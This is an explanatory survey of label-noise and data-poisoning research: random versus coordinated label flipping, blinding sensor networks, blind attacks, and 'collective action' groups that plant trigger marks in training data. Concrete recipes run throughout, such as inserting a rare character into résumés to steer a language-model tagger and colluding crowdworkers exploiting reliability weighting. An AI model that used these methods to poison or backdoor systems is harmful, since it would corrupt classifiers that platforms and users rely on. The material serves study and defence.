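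Results for linear models differ by training method. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can make adversarial risk extremely large, even when the true function is robust and overfitting is benign for standard risk. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that adversarially trained linear classifiers can come close to the best possible standard and adversarial risk, provided the permitted changes are moderate.

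### Human mistakes and random ones

People don't make labelling mistakes uniformly. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and about 9% of the majority labels were wrong. One worker labelled each image in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 40% of the labels were wrong.

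Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit these labels exactly, and compared them with networks trained on uniform noise at the same rates. On both data sets, uniform noise made the networks more vulnerable to PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

Their explanation is that human errors fall mostly in the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare in the data. Suppose ten common kinds of message make up half of all mail and 10,000 rare kinds make up the other half, and that one wrong label endangers every message of its kind. If 10% of the labels in a training set of 2,000 messages are flipped, 200 are wrong. Uniform noise puts about ten wrong labels on each common kind, which endangers half of all mail. If all 200 errors fall on rare kinds, they endanger at most 200 of those 10,000 kinds,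 or 1% of all mail.

Paleka and Sanyal checked this with memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an image when it wasn't trained on that image. Rare images tend to score high, and so did the CIFAR-10 images that people had mislabelled. This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Many of the mislabelled images may be ambiguous, so that fitting the wrong label distorts the boundary less.

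The comparison is reversed for accuracy. Wei and colleagues compared a standard network trained on human labels with one trained on synthetic labels. The synthetic labels confused the same pairs of classes equally often, but the images to mislabel were chosen at random.

| Test accuracy | Original labels | Synthetic errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | 92.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
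| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 92.9% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | 76.7% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

The second row overstates how bad human labels usually are, because Wei and colleagues chose a wrong label for that set whenever any of the three workers had given one. Some training methods designed for noisy labels also nearly eliminated the gap. *LARP* (2025), a study of data filtering, found similar results with uniform noise and with a set of these human labels that had 17% errors.

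The two findings are compatible, although they come from experiments with different kinds of synthetic noise. Workers often confused trucks with cars, and more so on some kinds of image than others. A network can learn such a pattern and repeat it on new images, which lowers its accuracy. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so a network that fits them must memorise them one by one, including many in the crowded regions where most inputs lie.

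## When is randomising the best strategy available?

A group that knows the right labels usually does the most damage by giving the wrong label every time. Randomising works better if the learner can work out who supplied each label, or if the group supplies more than half of the data to a learner that knows how often the labels are wrong. A group that doesn't know the right labels may have no better strategy than choosing labels at random, although agreeing on a guess is sometimes worth the risk.

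### The best flip probability with two classes

Suppose the group supplies a share α of the labels and gets each one wrong with probability q, while everyone else labels correctly. The flip rate is then η = αq. The learner knows η but can't tell which labels came from the group.

By the rough measure used earlier, n labels are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. That value falls to zero at η = 1/2 and rises again beyond it, because a learner who knows that most labels are wrong can swap them all. The group therefore wants αq to be as close to 1/2 as possible:

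- If α is at most 1/2, αq can't exceed 1/2, so the best choice is q = 1, or always inverting.
- If α is above 1/2, the best choice is q = 1/(2α).

The table shows what 100,000 labels are worth when the group supplies 80% of them.

| Strategy | q | Flip rate | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Partial randomising | 0.625 | 50% | 0 |
| Always inverting | 1 | 80% | 36,000 |

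The members can reach q = 0.625 if a quarter of them invert labels while the others toss coins. The inverters supply 20% of all labels, which cancels the 20% that honest people supply, and the remaining 60% is noise.

Partial randomising is the best strategy only if the learner knows the flip rate, or at least knows that most labels are wrong. Plain ERM doesn't use that knowledge, so if the 80% group always inverts its labels, ERM picks the worst rule available. The resulting filter is always wrong, which does more harm than guessing. But with a few trusted labels, the learner could detect the problem and fix the filter by reversing its answers, which wouldn't work if the flip rate were one half.

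### Blinding a network of sensors

Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors, such as radios that check whether a frequency is in use. Each sensor makes a yes-or-no decision and sends it to a fusion centre, which combines the reports into one verdict. The centre is "blind" if the reports carry no information, leaving it only the prior odds to go by. In 2009 Stefano Marano, Vincenzo Matta and Lang Tong worked out what share of compromised sensors makes a correct decision impossible, assuming that the attackers know the true state.

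Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, dropped that assumption. Their compromised sensors have only their own readings, which are as accurate as those of honest sensors. Let P₁₀ be the probability that a compromised sensor reports a signal when it has detected none, and P₀₁ the probability that it reports none when it has detected one. Let D be the difference between how often an honest sensor reports a signal when there is one and when there isn't. Across the whole network, that difference shrinks to

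D × (1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)).

The centre is blind when α(P₁₀ + P₀₁) = 1. Neither probability can exceed one, so attackers must control at least half of the sensors to blind it. If the two probabilities are equal, the condition becomes q = 1/(2α), as before. For attackers who control less than half of the sensors, Kailkhura and colleagues had already shown that always inverting is best when the network is very large. Always inverting is also best for them in a network of any size if the centre knows their strategy and responds optimally.

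D cancels out of the condition, so the threshold doesn't depend on how accurate the sensors are, provided the compromised ones are as accurate as the rest. A group with poorer judgement must supply a larger share of the data to blind the learner. If honest labellers are right 95% of the time and the group's members would be right only 70% of the time, the group can blind the learner by always inverting its labels when it supplies 69% of the data.

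The condition also depends only on the sum of the two flip probabilities. A group that supplies 80% of the data needs a sum of 1.25, which it can reach by labelling all spam "not spam" and a quarter of legitimate mail "spam". The "spam" label then appears on 20% of both kinds of mail, so it doesn't help a learner tell them apart. A group that labels everything "not spam" has a sum of one, which is enough only if it supplies all the data. It can outvote honest users once it supplies more than half the data, but a learner who knows the group does this can trust every "spam" label, since only honest users give it.

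Blinding a learner is harder when there are more possible answers. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) reports a "tremendous improvement" in security as the number of symbols a sensor can send increases. To hide the true label, the group has to make every wrong label as common as the true one, which requires controlling 90% of the data in the handwritten-digit task. Controlling 50% was enough to overturn a plain vote when the group agreed to answer "7" to everything, but a learner that knows the group does this can discount the sevens.

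### When the learner can tell members apart

If the learner knows which labels come from the group and knows that the group always inverts, it can swap those labels back and lose nothing. In general, n labels are then worth

n(1 − α) + nα(1 − 2q)²

clean ones. The second term is the group's contribution, which is zero only at q = 1/2. The coin toss is therefore best for an identified group of any size.

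The table compares the two strategies for a group that supplies 20% of 100,000 labels.

| Equivalent clean labels | Coin toss | Always inverting |
|---|---|---|
| Learner can't tell members apart | 64,000 | 36,000 |
| Learner can identify members | 80,000 | 100,000 |

If a group is unsure which kind of learner it faces, the figures in the two rows imply that the coin toss leaves fewer usable labels on average when the chance of identification is above about 58%.

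Learners can often estimate who is reliable without knowing any of the right answers. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the truth for certain. Crowdsourcing platforms still use the method, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes the two steps that it alternates between, which are steps 2 and 3 here:

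1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each person's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often that person gives each label for each true class.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose five people label the same large set of messages, half of which are spam. Three are honest and right 90% of the time. The fourth judges equally well but always gives the opposite label, so she is right 10% of the time. The fifth tosses a coin. The majority vote is right on 86% of messages. The honest labellers each agree with it on 87% of messages, the inverter on 23% and the coin-tosser on 61%. Further rounds of estimation bring these figures close to the labellers' true accuracies of 90%, 10% and 50%.

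If two honest labellers call a message "spam" and the other three people call it "not spam", a majority vote would let it through. The method ignores the coin-tosser and treats the inverter's "not spam" as evidence of spam, with the same weight as an honest labeller's "spam". This makes the odds 81 to 1 that the message is spam.

The method needs several people to label the same items, and many labels from each person, but users who judge only their own mail overlap mainly on bulk messages. The labels alone also don't show which side is honest, because a group that is 60% honest and 40% inverting produces the same pattern as one that is 40% honest and 60% inverting. Starting from the majority vote favours the larger side, so if inverters outnumber everyone else, the method could classify honest people as the liars. It also assumes that people make mistakes independently, so members who agree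 on the same false answers seem to confirm one another.

### A game between the group and the learner

In practice, a learner can identify some members of the group and not others, and the group doesn't know how well the learner will do. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, treated this as a game. The group chooses its flip probability, the fusion centre guesses that probability, and neither sees the other's choice. The centre uses the rule that would work best if its guess were right. They simulated a network of 20 sensors, each with a 10% chance of misreading the true state.

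The centre judges several states at once, so it has more reports from each sensor to compare. The table shows the group's best strategy when the centre knows how many sensors are compromised but not which ones.

| Compromised sensors | 4 states at once | 10 states at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| 8 of 20 | Invert with probability 82%, otherwise coin toss | Invert with probability 8%, otherwise coin toss |
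| 9 of 20 | Always invert | Invert with probability 50%, otherwise coin toss |

The centre can easily locate a small group of compromised sensors, so such a group does best by sending uninformative reports. A group of nearly half the sensors is hard to locate from four reports per sensor, and it gains more by pushing the centre towards the wrong answer. A group of intermediate size has to keep its policy unpredictable, because the centre could exploit either policy if it could predict which one the group would use. With six compromised sensors, the centre makes only about four errors in 10,000 decisions, so chance has some effect on the comparison between strategies.

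But when the centre knew only the probability that each sensor was compromised, always inverting was the best strategy at probabilities of 30%, 40% and 45%, even with ten states. At 40%, the compromised sensors outnumber the honest ones in about 13% of networks and tie with them in another 12%. If the centre is always wrong in the first case and wrong half of the time in the second, its error rate is 18.6%, close to the 19.2% that Abrardo and colleagues measured with four states and the 18.7% they measured with ten. So nearly all of the errors come from networks in which at least half of the sensors are inverters.

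The coin toss is also the best strategy only against a learner that flips inverted reports back. Many defences discard suspects instead. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes one that counts how often each sensor's reports disagree with the centre's final decision and isolates the worst offenders. Against two such schemes that Abrardo and colleagues compared with their own, always inverting is the best strategy, even though inverters are easier to spot. The learner gains no more by discarding an inverter than by discarding a coin-tosser, and each inverter it misses does more harm than a missed coin-tosser would.

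### When the group doesn't know the answers

All of this assumes that members can recognise the right label better than chance. Suppose they can't tell spam from legitimate mail at all. A member who answers "spam" with probability p, whatever the message, flips legitimate labels with probability p and spam labels with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to one, so by the blinding condition such a group can't blind an informed learner while anyone honest is left.

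The choice of p still affects how much information the labels carry. With equally common classes, a clean label carries one bit. If the group supplies 20% of the data, each label carries 0.53 bits when members toss coins and 0.61 bits when they all give the same fixed answer. The coin toss is best for the group because, by symmetry, answering "spam" 30% of the time gives the learner as much information as answering it 70% of the time. Choosing between those two rates at random for each message is equivalent to a coin toss, and hiding that choice from the learner can't give it more information.

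Coin tosses also give the group the best guarantee that holds whatever the true rule is. Suppose the group has to label ten messages and any combination of right answers is possible. A fixed list of labels might match the right answers exactly, and then the group has flipped nothing. Coin tosses get five labels wrong on average, whatever the right answers are. No method can guarantee a higher average, because every method gets exactly five wrong when averaged over all 1,024 combinations.

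Both arguments fail if members know something that breaks the symmetry. If they know that only 40% of mail is spam, they can call everything "spam" and be wrong 60% of the time. With rarer classes, this can even cause more errors than inverting fairly good judgements. Kailkhura and colleagues worked out how to maximise the number of wrong reports when the attacker doesn't know how the centre combines them. Their result depends on how common a signal is compared with how accurate the sensors are.

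Suppose 1% of mail is phishing, and a member recognises 90% of it but also suspects 5% of safe mail. Most of her suspicions are wrong, so inverting them would mostly produce correct labels. Inverting all her judgements would make 95% of her labels wrong, compared with 99% if she called everything "phishing".

### Attacks that need almost no knowledge

Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016), in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, asked how much harm an attacker can guarantee without seeing the training data or knowing the learner's algorithm. The attacker knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given family. He might be a spy's accomplice, or an ordinary user who feeds an online service false data to stop it working out his income. He adds whole examples, inputs as well as labels, so he has more freedom than an attacker who can only change labels.

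They study two attacks. In the uniform attack, the false examples come evenly from the whole space of possible data, and the learner knows this. In the mimic attack, they come from a distribution that could plausibly have been the true one, and the learner knows only the family and the share of false data. Beatson and colleagues use α for the share of true data. Written in terms of the group share instead, the effective sample size is at most

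- n(1 − α)²/α × the volume of the data space, under the uniform attack;
- n(1 − 2α)²/α, under the mimic attack.

The numerators match the two strategies for labels. Coin tossing multiplies the difference between two rules by 1 − α, and inverting multiplies it by 1 − 2α. Mimicry works like inverting. If the true distribution is F₁ and the group imitates F₂, the learner's data follow (1 − α)F₁ + αF₂. If the true distribution is F₂ and the group imitates F₁, they follow αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂. The difference between these mixtures is 1 − 2α times the difference between F₁ and F₂, so it is zero at α = 1/2.

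The table gives both limits for 100,000 examples, with a volume of one for the uniform attack.

| Group share | Honest examples | Limit under uniform attack | Limit under mimic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80,000 | None | None |
| 30% | 70,000 | None | 53,000 |
| 40% | 60,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 55,000 | 67,000 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100,000, which is no limit. A NIPS 2016 review of *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* pointed out that, oddly, the mimic formula appears to make the sample 6.4 times larger when 10% of the data is false. The mimic formula restricts the learner only when the group supplies more than a quarter of the data. At a volume of one, the uniform formula shows no loss beyond the false examples themselves until the group supplies more than half of the data.

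The zero in the last row comes from a separate result. When the group supplies at least half of the data, it can make two candidate distributions look identical. It uses enough of its data to support the false distribution and balance the honest data, and fills the rest with examples that would look the same whichever distribution was true. The 80% group's mixture of inverters and coin-tossers works the same way.

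These formulas follow from lower bounds on any learner's worst-case error. Beatson and colleagues say that the bounds may not be tight, so the attacks could do more harm than the table suggests. The uniform column is only a rough guide because, for continuous data, the volume factor changes with the units of measurement, although the amount of information in the data doesn't.

Members can carry out the mimic attack without knowing the truth, but they have to agree on which distribution to imitate. If each imitated a different one, their examples would spread out and look more like those of the uniform attack.

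When attackers agree on a guess, the harm they do depends on whether the guess is right. Suppose one of two newsletters is spam and the other is wanted, and a group with 40% of the labels doesn't know which is which. The members pick one at random and all treat it as the spam. If they pick wrongly, 40% of the labels are wrong, and each label is worth 0.04 clean ones. If they pick correctly, no labels are wrong, each is worth 1, and the group has helped the learner. The average is 0.52. If the members use separate coin tosses instead, 20% of the labels are wrong whichever newsletter is spam, and each label is worth 0.36, so coin tosses do more harm on average. The mimic bound describes the case where the group guesses wrongly, which the learner has to allow for because the group's choice can't be known.

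A group with 60% of the labels might still prefer to gamble on an agreed guess. If it guesses wrongly about the newsletters, 60% of the labels are wrong and a majority vote blocks the wanted one. If it tosses coins instead, only 30% are wrong and the vote comes out right. A group that needs to overturn the filter's answer therefore has an even chance with an agreed guess and, given enough data, almost none with coins.

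### Does it help to see the data?

One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether an attacker who knows the true distribution would ever choose the same false data as one who doesn't. Blanc and Valiant instead settle what an attacker who already knows the distribution gains by also seeing the sample. They call the attacker adaptive if it sees the sample and oblivious if it has to commit beforehand.

The learner can cancel that gain by training on a random part of a larger sample. For an algorithm that uses n examples, the full bound on the larger sample's size is on the order of

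n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴

examples. Here ε is the largest difference that the two adversaries may make to the probability of any outcome, and d is the number of versions of each example that the attacker can produce. For label flips in a two-class task d is 2, so the size doesn't depend on how many different inputs exist. With ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁴ alone is 10,000.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that an oblivious adversary can imitate an adaptive one by randomising. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the attacker may change half of them. An adaptive attacker can look at the sample and change whichever result is rarer, so that the learner gets all zeros half of the time and all ones the other half. No single plan made in advance produces that pattern, but an oblivious attacker can toss a coin of his own to decide whether to commit to "all zeros" or "all ones".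 Blanc and Valiant prove that a random choice among committed plans can always come close to what the adaptive attacker achieves, provided the learner trains on a small random part of the data.

A learner who trains on everything it collects doesn't get this protection, and for some tasks the extra data are unavoidable. One such task is estimating how many different values a distribution covers when an attacker can delete examples. With up to a million values, the learner needs roughly a thousand examples against an oblivious attacker and roughly a million against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The natural method counts how often values repeat, but an adaptive attacker sees the sample and can delete the repeats. Later work found a task with infinitely many possible examples that is learnable when an oblivious attacker adds data but not when an adaptive one does. This can't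 happen with two-class label flipping, because each example has only two versions.

On the line with a boundary at 50, an attacker can choose which labels to flip without seeing the points, as long as he knows where the true boundary is. Suppose there are now 10,000 points at random positions between 0 and 100, and he commits to flipping every label between 59 and 69 before he sees any of them. He flips about 1,000 labels, while only about 900 points lie between 50 and 59, so the learner's boundary moves to 69 about 99 times in 100. This gives the same 19% error as choosing the flips by hand. If he didn't know the true boundary and flipped a stretch of the same length at a random place on the line, the learner's boundary would stay where it was about two times in three.

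## Does a group acting on a platform need to coordinate?

A small group has to coordinate to teach a platform's classifier something specific. In one experiment, fewer than 125 résumés in a training set of 25,000 were enough to steer a classifier, because they all carried the same unusual mark and the same label. If the same people had picked their labels separately and at random, the flip rate would have been below half a percent, which would hardly affect most learners. The group's goal determines how much its members have to agree on and whether they must pool their data first.

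### How a tiny group plants a signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents the model that most later work builds on. Each person supplies one training example. A group making up a share α of the people edits its examples by a common rule, everyone else submits ordinary data, and the platform trains on the mixture. To plant a signal, members add a mark to their inputs, such as an odd formatting character in a résumé, and attach a target label, such as "web developer". The group's success is the share of new inputs that the trained model gives the target label when the mark is added.

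Hardt and colleagues proved that

success ≥ 1 − (1 − α)/α × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

- (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary examples for each example from the group.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark.
- Δ is the largest lead that another label has over the target label on any marked input in the ordinary data. It can't exceed one.
- ε measures how far the classifier departs from an ideal one, which always gives the most common label for each input. It is zero for the ideal classifier, and the guarantee disappears as it approaches one half.

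For an ideal classifier the last factor is Δ, and the bound follows from counting votes. The target label loses on a marked input only if the ordinary examples of that input outvote the group's. The bound assumes that the group is a cross-section of the population, so its marked examples are distributed like the marked inputs the classifier later receives. If the group loses on an input, that input's share of the marked inputs is therefore at most (1 − α)Δ/α times its share of the ordinary data. Summing over all such inputs gives a failure rate of at most (1 − α)ξΔ/α.

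Suppose a platform trains on 100,000 résumés, and 500 people add a mark that only one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains. Even if every ordinary résumé with the mark has a label other than the group's target (Δ = 1), the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or about 98%. About 500 marked résumés have the target label and only about ten don't. A group this small can succeed because almost none of the other 99,500 résumés contain the mark.

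If the 500 people instead left their résumés unmarked and picked one of ten job labels at random, about 450 labels would be wrong, a flip rate of 0.45% spread over every kind of résumé. Partial coordination would do little better. If they all added the mark but chose labels at random, each label would appear on about 50 marked résumés, so the mark would not predict any one label. If they all chose the same label but each invented a different mark, the classifier would have only one example of each mark.

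The rarer the mark is among ordinary inputs, the smaller the group can be. For an ideal classifier with Δ = 1, a group needs at most 0.1% of the data to reach a 90% success rate if one ordinary input in 10,000 has the mark, 9% if one in 100 has it, and 50% if one in ten has it.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tags each résumé with up to ten IT skills. Members of the group inserted an unused dash symbol after every 20 words and changed the label to the target skill. This worked consistently when they edited well under 0.5% of the training set. The spacing of the symbol hardly mattered, but the group was less successful when the model made fewer passes through the data.

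### When other people's random labels help

When members can edit their text but not their labels, only those who already have the target label add the mark. In the résumé experiment, about 10% of them had to take part for the model to include the target skill among its predictions, and even then it didn't reliably rank that skill first. That share was 1% of the whole data set for database administrators and 5% for software developers.

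Hardt and colleagues suspected that the rest of the text influenced the model too strongly. If a résumé describes ten years of database work, a dash has to outweigh all of that before the model puts "web developer" first. They tested this by randomising 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in the training data. Even a little randomising sharply increased the group's success in controlling the top prediction, because it weakened the link between ordinary text and skills.

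Random labels from outsiders can therefore help a coordinated group, even when they are too few to defeat the classifier. The group would have little reason to add random labels itself, because a group that can randomise 10% of the labels can also choose its edits, and it then needs less than 0.5% of the data to plant the signal directly.

### Planting, preventing and erasing

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, by Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, compares three aims.

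| Aim | What members submit | Must they pool data to choose labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting: marked inputs should get a chosen label | The mark, with the chosen label | No |
| Preventing: marked inputs should get any label except one | The mark, with the most common of the other labels | Yes, for the best results |
| Erasing: the classifier should ignore some feature | Their real inputs, with the label most common among people who match them in everything else | Yes |

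Planting requires members to agree on a label, but they don't have to estimate anything. When they want to prevent a label, the best substitute may depend on the kind of input.

Suppose a group wants a car-rating site to stop calling a certain type of SUV "Excellent". The site holds 1,000 ordinary ratings for French-made SUVs of this type and 1,000 for German-made ones. Each set includes 500 "Excellent" ratings and 50 "Poor" ones. The French-made SUVs also have 300 "Good" and 150 "Average" ratings, while the German-made ones have 150 "Good" and 300 "Average". The next table shows how many ratings the group must add before another label overtakes "Excellent".

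| Label the members use | French cars | German cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Poor" | 451 | 451 | 902 |
| Always "Good" | 201 | 351 | 552 |
| The runner-up in each country | 201 | 201 | 402 |
| A random choice among the three other labels | About 600 | About 600 | About 1,200 |
| A random choice among all four labels | Never | Never | Never |

Members who choose at random among the three labels other than "Excellent" still succeed, but they need three times as many ratings as the best strategy. They have agreed on which cars to rate and which label to avoid, so their ratings never support "Excellent". Fully random ratings fail no matter how many there are, as they did with the handwritten digits.

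Gauthier and colleagues simulated a similar site with one million users and the same four labels. A group of just under 5% of users was enough to plant any label on one type of SUV except "Excellent", which needed no planting because it was already the most common. About 3% of users were enough to prevent "Excellent".

In both cases, the group could guarantee success in advance only if it included about 10% of users. Members calculate the guarantee from their own pooled data, so they must allow for the chance that their sample is unrepresentative. This allowance is so large that a small group gets no guarantee even for "Excellent", where success is certain. On a larger site, the same percentage of users is a larger sample, so the guarantee improves. Gauthier and colleagues infer that larger platforms are more exposed to groups, but for planting, this comparison shows only that groups can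 be more confident, not that they succeed more often.

A random subset of 2,000 members worked well for estimating the runner-up labels. Smaller subsets gave erratic label choices, and larger ones left too few members for calculating the guarantee. The estimated labels gave a better guarantee than any fixed label, but always using "Good" came close because "Good" was the runner-up for most of the SUVs. The comparison covers only guarantees, so it doesn't show how much estimation would improve actual success.

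The simulated members were a random sample of users. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so a real group's data would be less representative of other users. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* shows that similar guarantees hold despite such differences, with an added error proportional to them.

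### Erasing a feature by changing labels alone

Of the three aims, erasing is the closest to label flipping, because members leave their inputs unchanged. It also needs a much larger group, because everyone else has supplied labels for the same ordinary inputs. Let τ be the largest change the feature makes to any label's probability, averaged over inputs. Hardt and colleagues proved that, against an ideal classifier, a group with a share α of the data has a success rate of at least 1 − 2τ(1 − α)/α. If τ is 1%, the group needs nearly 17% of the data for this bound to guarantee a 90% success rate, compared with 0.1% for planting a sufficiently rare mark.

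A group may want to erase a sensitive feature such as sex. Suppose freelancers on a platform describe themselves as "junior" or "senior", and a classifier learns to rank newcomers from these labels. At a certain level of experience, 700 of 1,000 men call themselves senior but only 400 of 1,000 women do. An ideal classifier then ranks men at that level as senior and women as junior. If 101 of the women who had chosen "junior" switch to "senior", the count among women becomes 501 senior to 499 junior, and the classifier ranks both sexes as senior. In a training set of 100,000, this changes about 0.1% of the labels.

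Choosing labels by coin toss wouldn't have the same effect. If 500 of the women did this, about 550 of the 1,000 would still be labelled "junior". If all 1,000 did, the two labels would be about equally common and the ranking would depend on chance. The women who switch don't need technical expertise, since each knows her own label, but they do need to know how comparable men describe themselves. They can learn this only from a published source or by pooling data with some of those men.

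### What poor coordination costs

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with groups in which some members got the instructions wrong. Members were supposed to insert a particular character after every 20 words and use the label "software developer". In the most damaging version, the mistaken members inserted one of four other characters and picked a label at random. For a group with 0.5% of the data, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as the share of mistaken members rose towards one half.

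Mistakes in the text alone did much less harm at this group size. Putting the right character in the wrong places did less harm than using a wrong character. Wrong characters did more harm when members chose them from the model's whole vocabulary than when they chose from a list of four. These differences mostly disappeared with larger groups.

A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% mistaken members did better than a group with 0.5% and 40% mistaken members. The training set had 20,000 résumés, so the smaller group supplied about 45 correct examples and five wrong ones, while the larger group supplied about 60 correct and 40 wrong. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, so its mistaken members must have hurt the group rather than just failing to help it.

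Karan and colleagues extended the planting bound to cover this. If α₁ is the share of the data from members who follow the rule and α₂ the share from those who don't, the bound loses an extra

(α₂/α₁) × overlap × ((1 − ε)Δ₂ + ε)/(1 − 2ε),

where "overlap" is how often the mistaken examples carry the intended mark, and Δ₂ is the lead that another label has over the target among those examples. The loss depends on the ratio of wrong members to right ones, which is 1 to 9 in the smaller group and 2 to 3 in the larger one. With everything else equal, the larger group's loss is six times as great.

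The formula also explains why random labels should do little harm in theory. They favour no particular rival label, so with enough data Δ₂ is zero or less and an ideal classifier would still give the target label. The damage in the experiment probably came from the classifier's imperfections. It had only about 100 edited résumés to learn from and may have treated similar characters in similar positions as the same mark.

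Unlike the deliberate random flipping discussed so far, this accidental noise harmed the group's plan rather than the classifier. The 40 mistaken members supplied 0.2% of the training data, far too little to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. Their random labels hurt the plan because they were concentrated on inputs that looked like the group's own. An infiltrator could do the same on purpose, and would need to know only what the mark looks like, not anything about software skills.

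Organisers also have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard economic model in which joining has a cost c and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate exceeds c/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, nobody gains by joining until the success rate passes 50%, after which everyone does. A rare mark makes this threshold easier to reach because it works with few members.

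### Groups that get in each other's way

A well-organised group can still fail if another group acts on the same platform. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant signals in the résumé data. A group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to nearly 25% when both acted. The worst conflicts are easy to predict, because two groups that use the same mark for different target labels cancel each other's effect. But sometimes both groups failed even with different marks, perhaps because the model treated the two characters used as marks as similar.

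Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the planting bound to any number of groups. Against an ideal classifier, each group's guarantee loses an extra

overlap × (share of the data held by groups with other targets)/(the group's own share).

Suppose one group has 1% of the data, a rival has 0.25%, and both use the same mark for different labels. The larger group would lose 25 percentage points from its guarantee, and the smaller one would lose 400, so it would have no guarantee. If only a tenth of each group's examples carried the other's mark, the losses would be 2.5 and 40 points. Groups with the same target don't cause this loss, so they can safely share a mark.

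A group may not know what the others are planning. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a later paper by largely the same researchers, offers guarantees that depend on how much a group knows. A group that knows nothing about the others has to assume the worst, while one that knows some totals about their plans can calculate a better guarantee. In this framework, a friendly group whose examples carry the same mark and label counts as extra votes. The researchers report that the guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US Census data.

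Coordination between groups can therefore matter as much as coordination within them. Organisers may only need to publish their marks so that others can avoid them, but then the platform and any infiltrator would also know what to look for.

Groups can also act on recommender systems by raising or lowering their ratings of chosen films. In experiments by Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. Neither very uniform nor very mixed groups had a clear advantage.

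### Workers who lie together

Workers on a crowdsourcing platform can't add a mark to the items they label, so they have to coordinate by choosing which items to mislabel.

Suppose five workers label each message as spam or not. Three are honest and right 90% of the time. The other two know the right answers but each lie about one message in 100. If they choose those messages independently, they almost never lie about the same one. A message with one lie gets the wrong majority label only if at least two of the honest workers also make a mistake, which happens 2.8% of the time. If the two liars agree on which messages to lie about, one mistake by an honest worker is enough, and the majority is wrong on 27% of those messages.

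Weighting workers by Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. The two liars are truthful on 99% of messages, so they look more reliable than the honest workers. If all three honest workers call a target "spam" and both liars call it "not spam", the honest votes give odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, for "spam", while the liars' votes give odds of about 99², or 9,801 to 1, for "not spam". The platform therefore accepts the liars' label on every target, however the honest workers vote.

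When the liars agree on which messages to mislabel, the error on those messages is 100%. If they chose messages independently, with the same number of lies per worker, the weighting would keep the error at 2.8%. Labeling every message by coin toss would also achieve far less than agreeing on a list, because the method ignores workers who label at random.

For the attack to work, the two liars must lie rarely as well as agree with each other. They gain influence by answering correctly nearly all the time, so they must know the right answers and keep their list of targets short. They also need the platform to give them both the same messages. The platform could prevent this by assigning workers at random from a large pool.

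### Training that limits each person's influence

Hardt and colleagues' bound describes a classifier only by its distance from the ideal, but two algorithms with similar accuracy may respond differently to the same group. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) argues that any study of a group's influence must account for the learning algorithm.

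Differentially private training is one example. Platforms use it to stop a model from revealing much about any individual in its training data. A common version changes each training step in two ways:

1. It works out how hard each example pushes the model's weights, and scales down any push above a fixed limit.
2. It adds random noise to the total before updating the weights.

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) found that both changes make it harder for a group to plant a signal. The paper proves lower bounds on the group's success that depend on its size and the strength of the privacy protection, and reports the same trend in neural networks trained on several data sets.

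The limit matters because unusual examples can push much harder than ordinary ones. Suppose 500 group members each push with a strength of 10, and 99,500 other people each push with a strength of 1. The members supply 0.5% of the data but nearly 5% of the total push. If the platform limits every push to 1, their share falls to 0.5%. The noise then hides part of their remaining push, although it tends to average out over many steps while the members' pushes add up.

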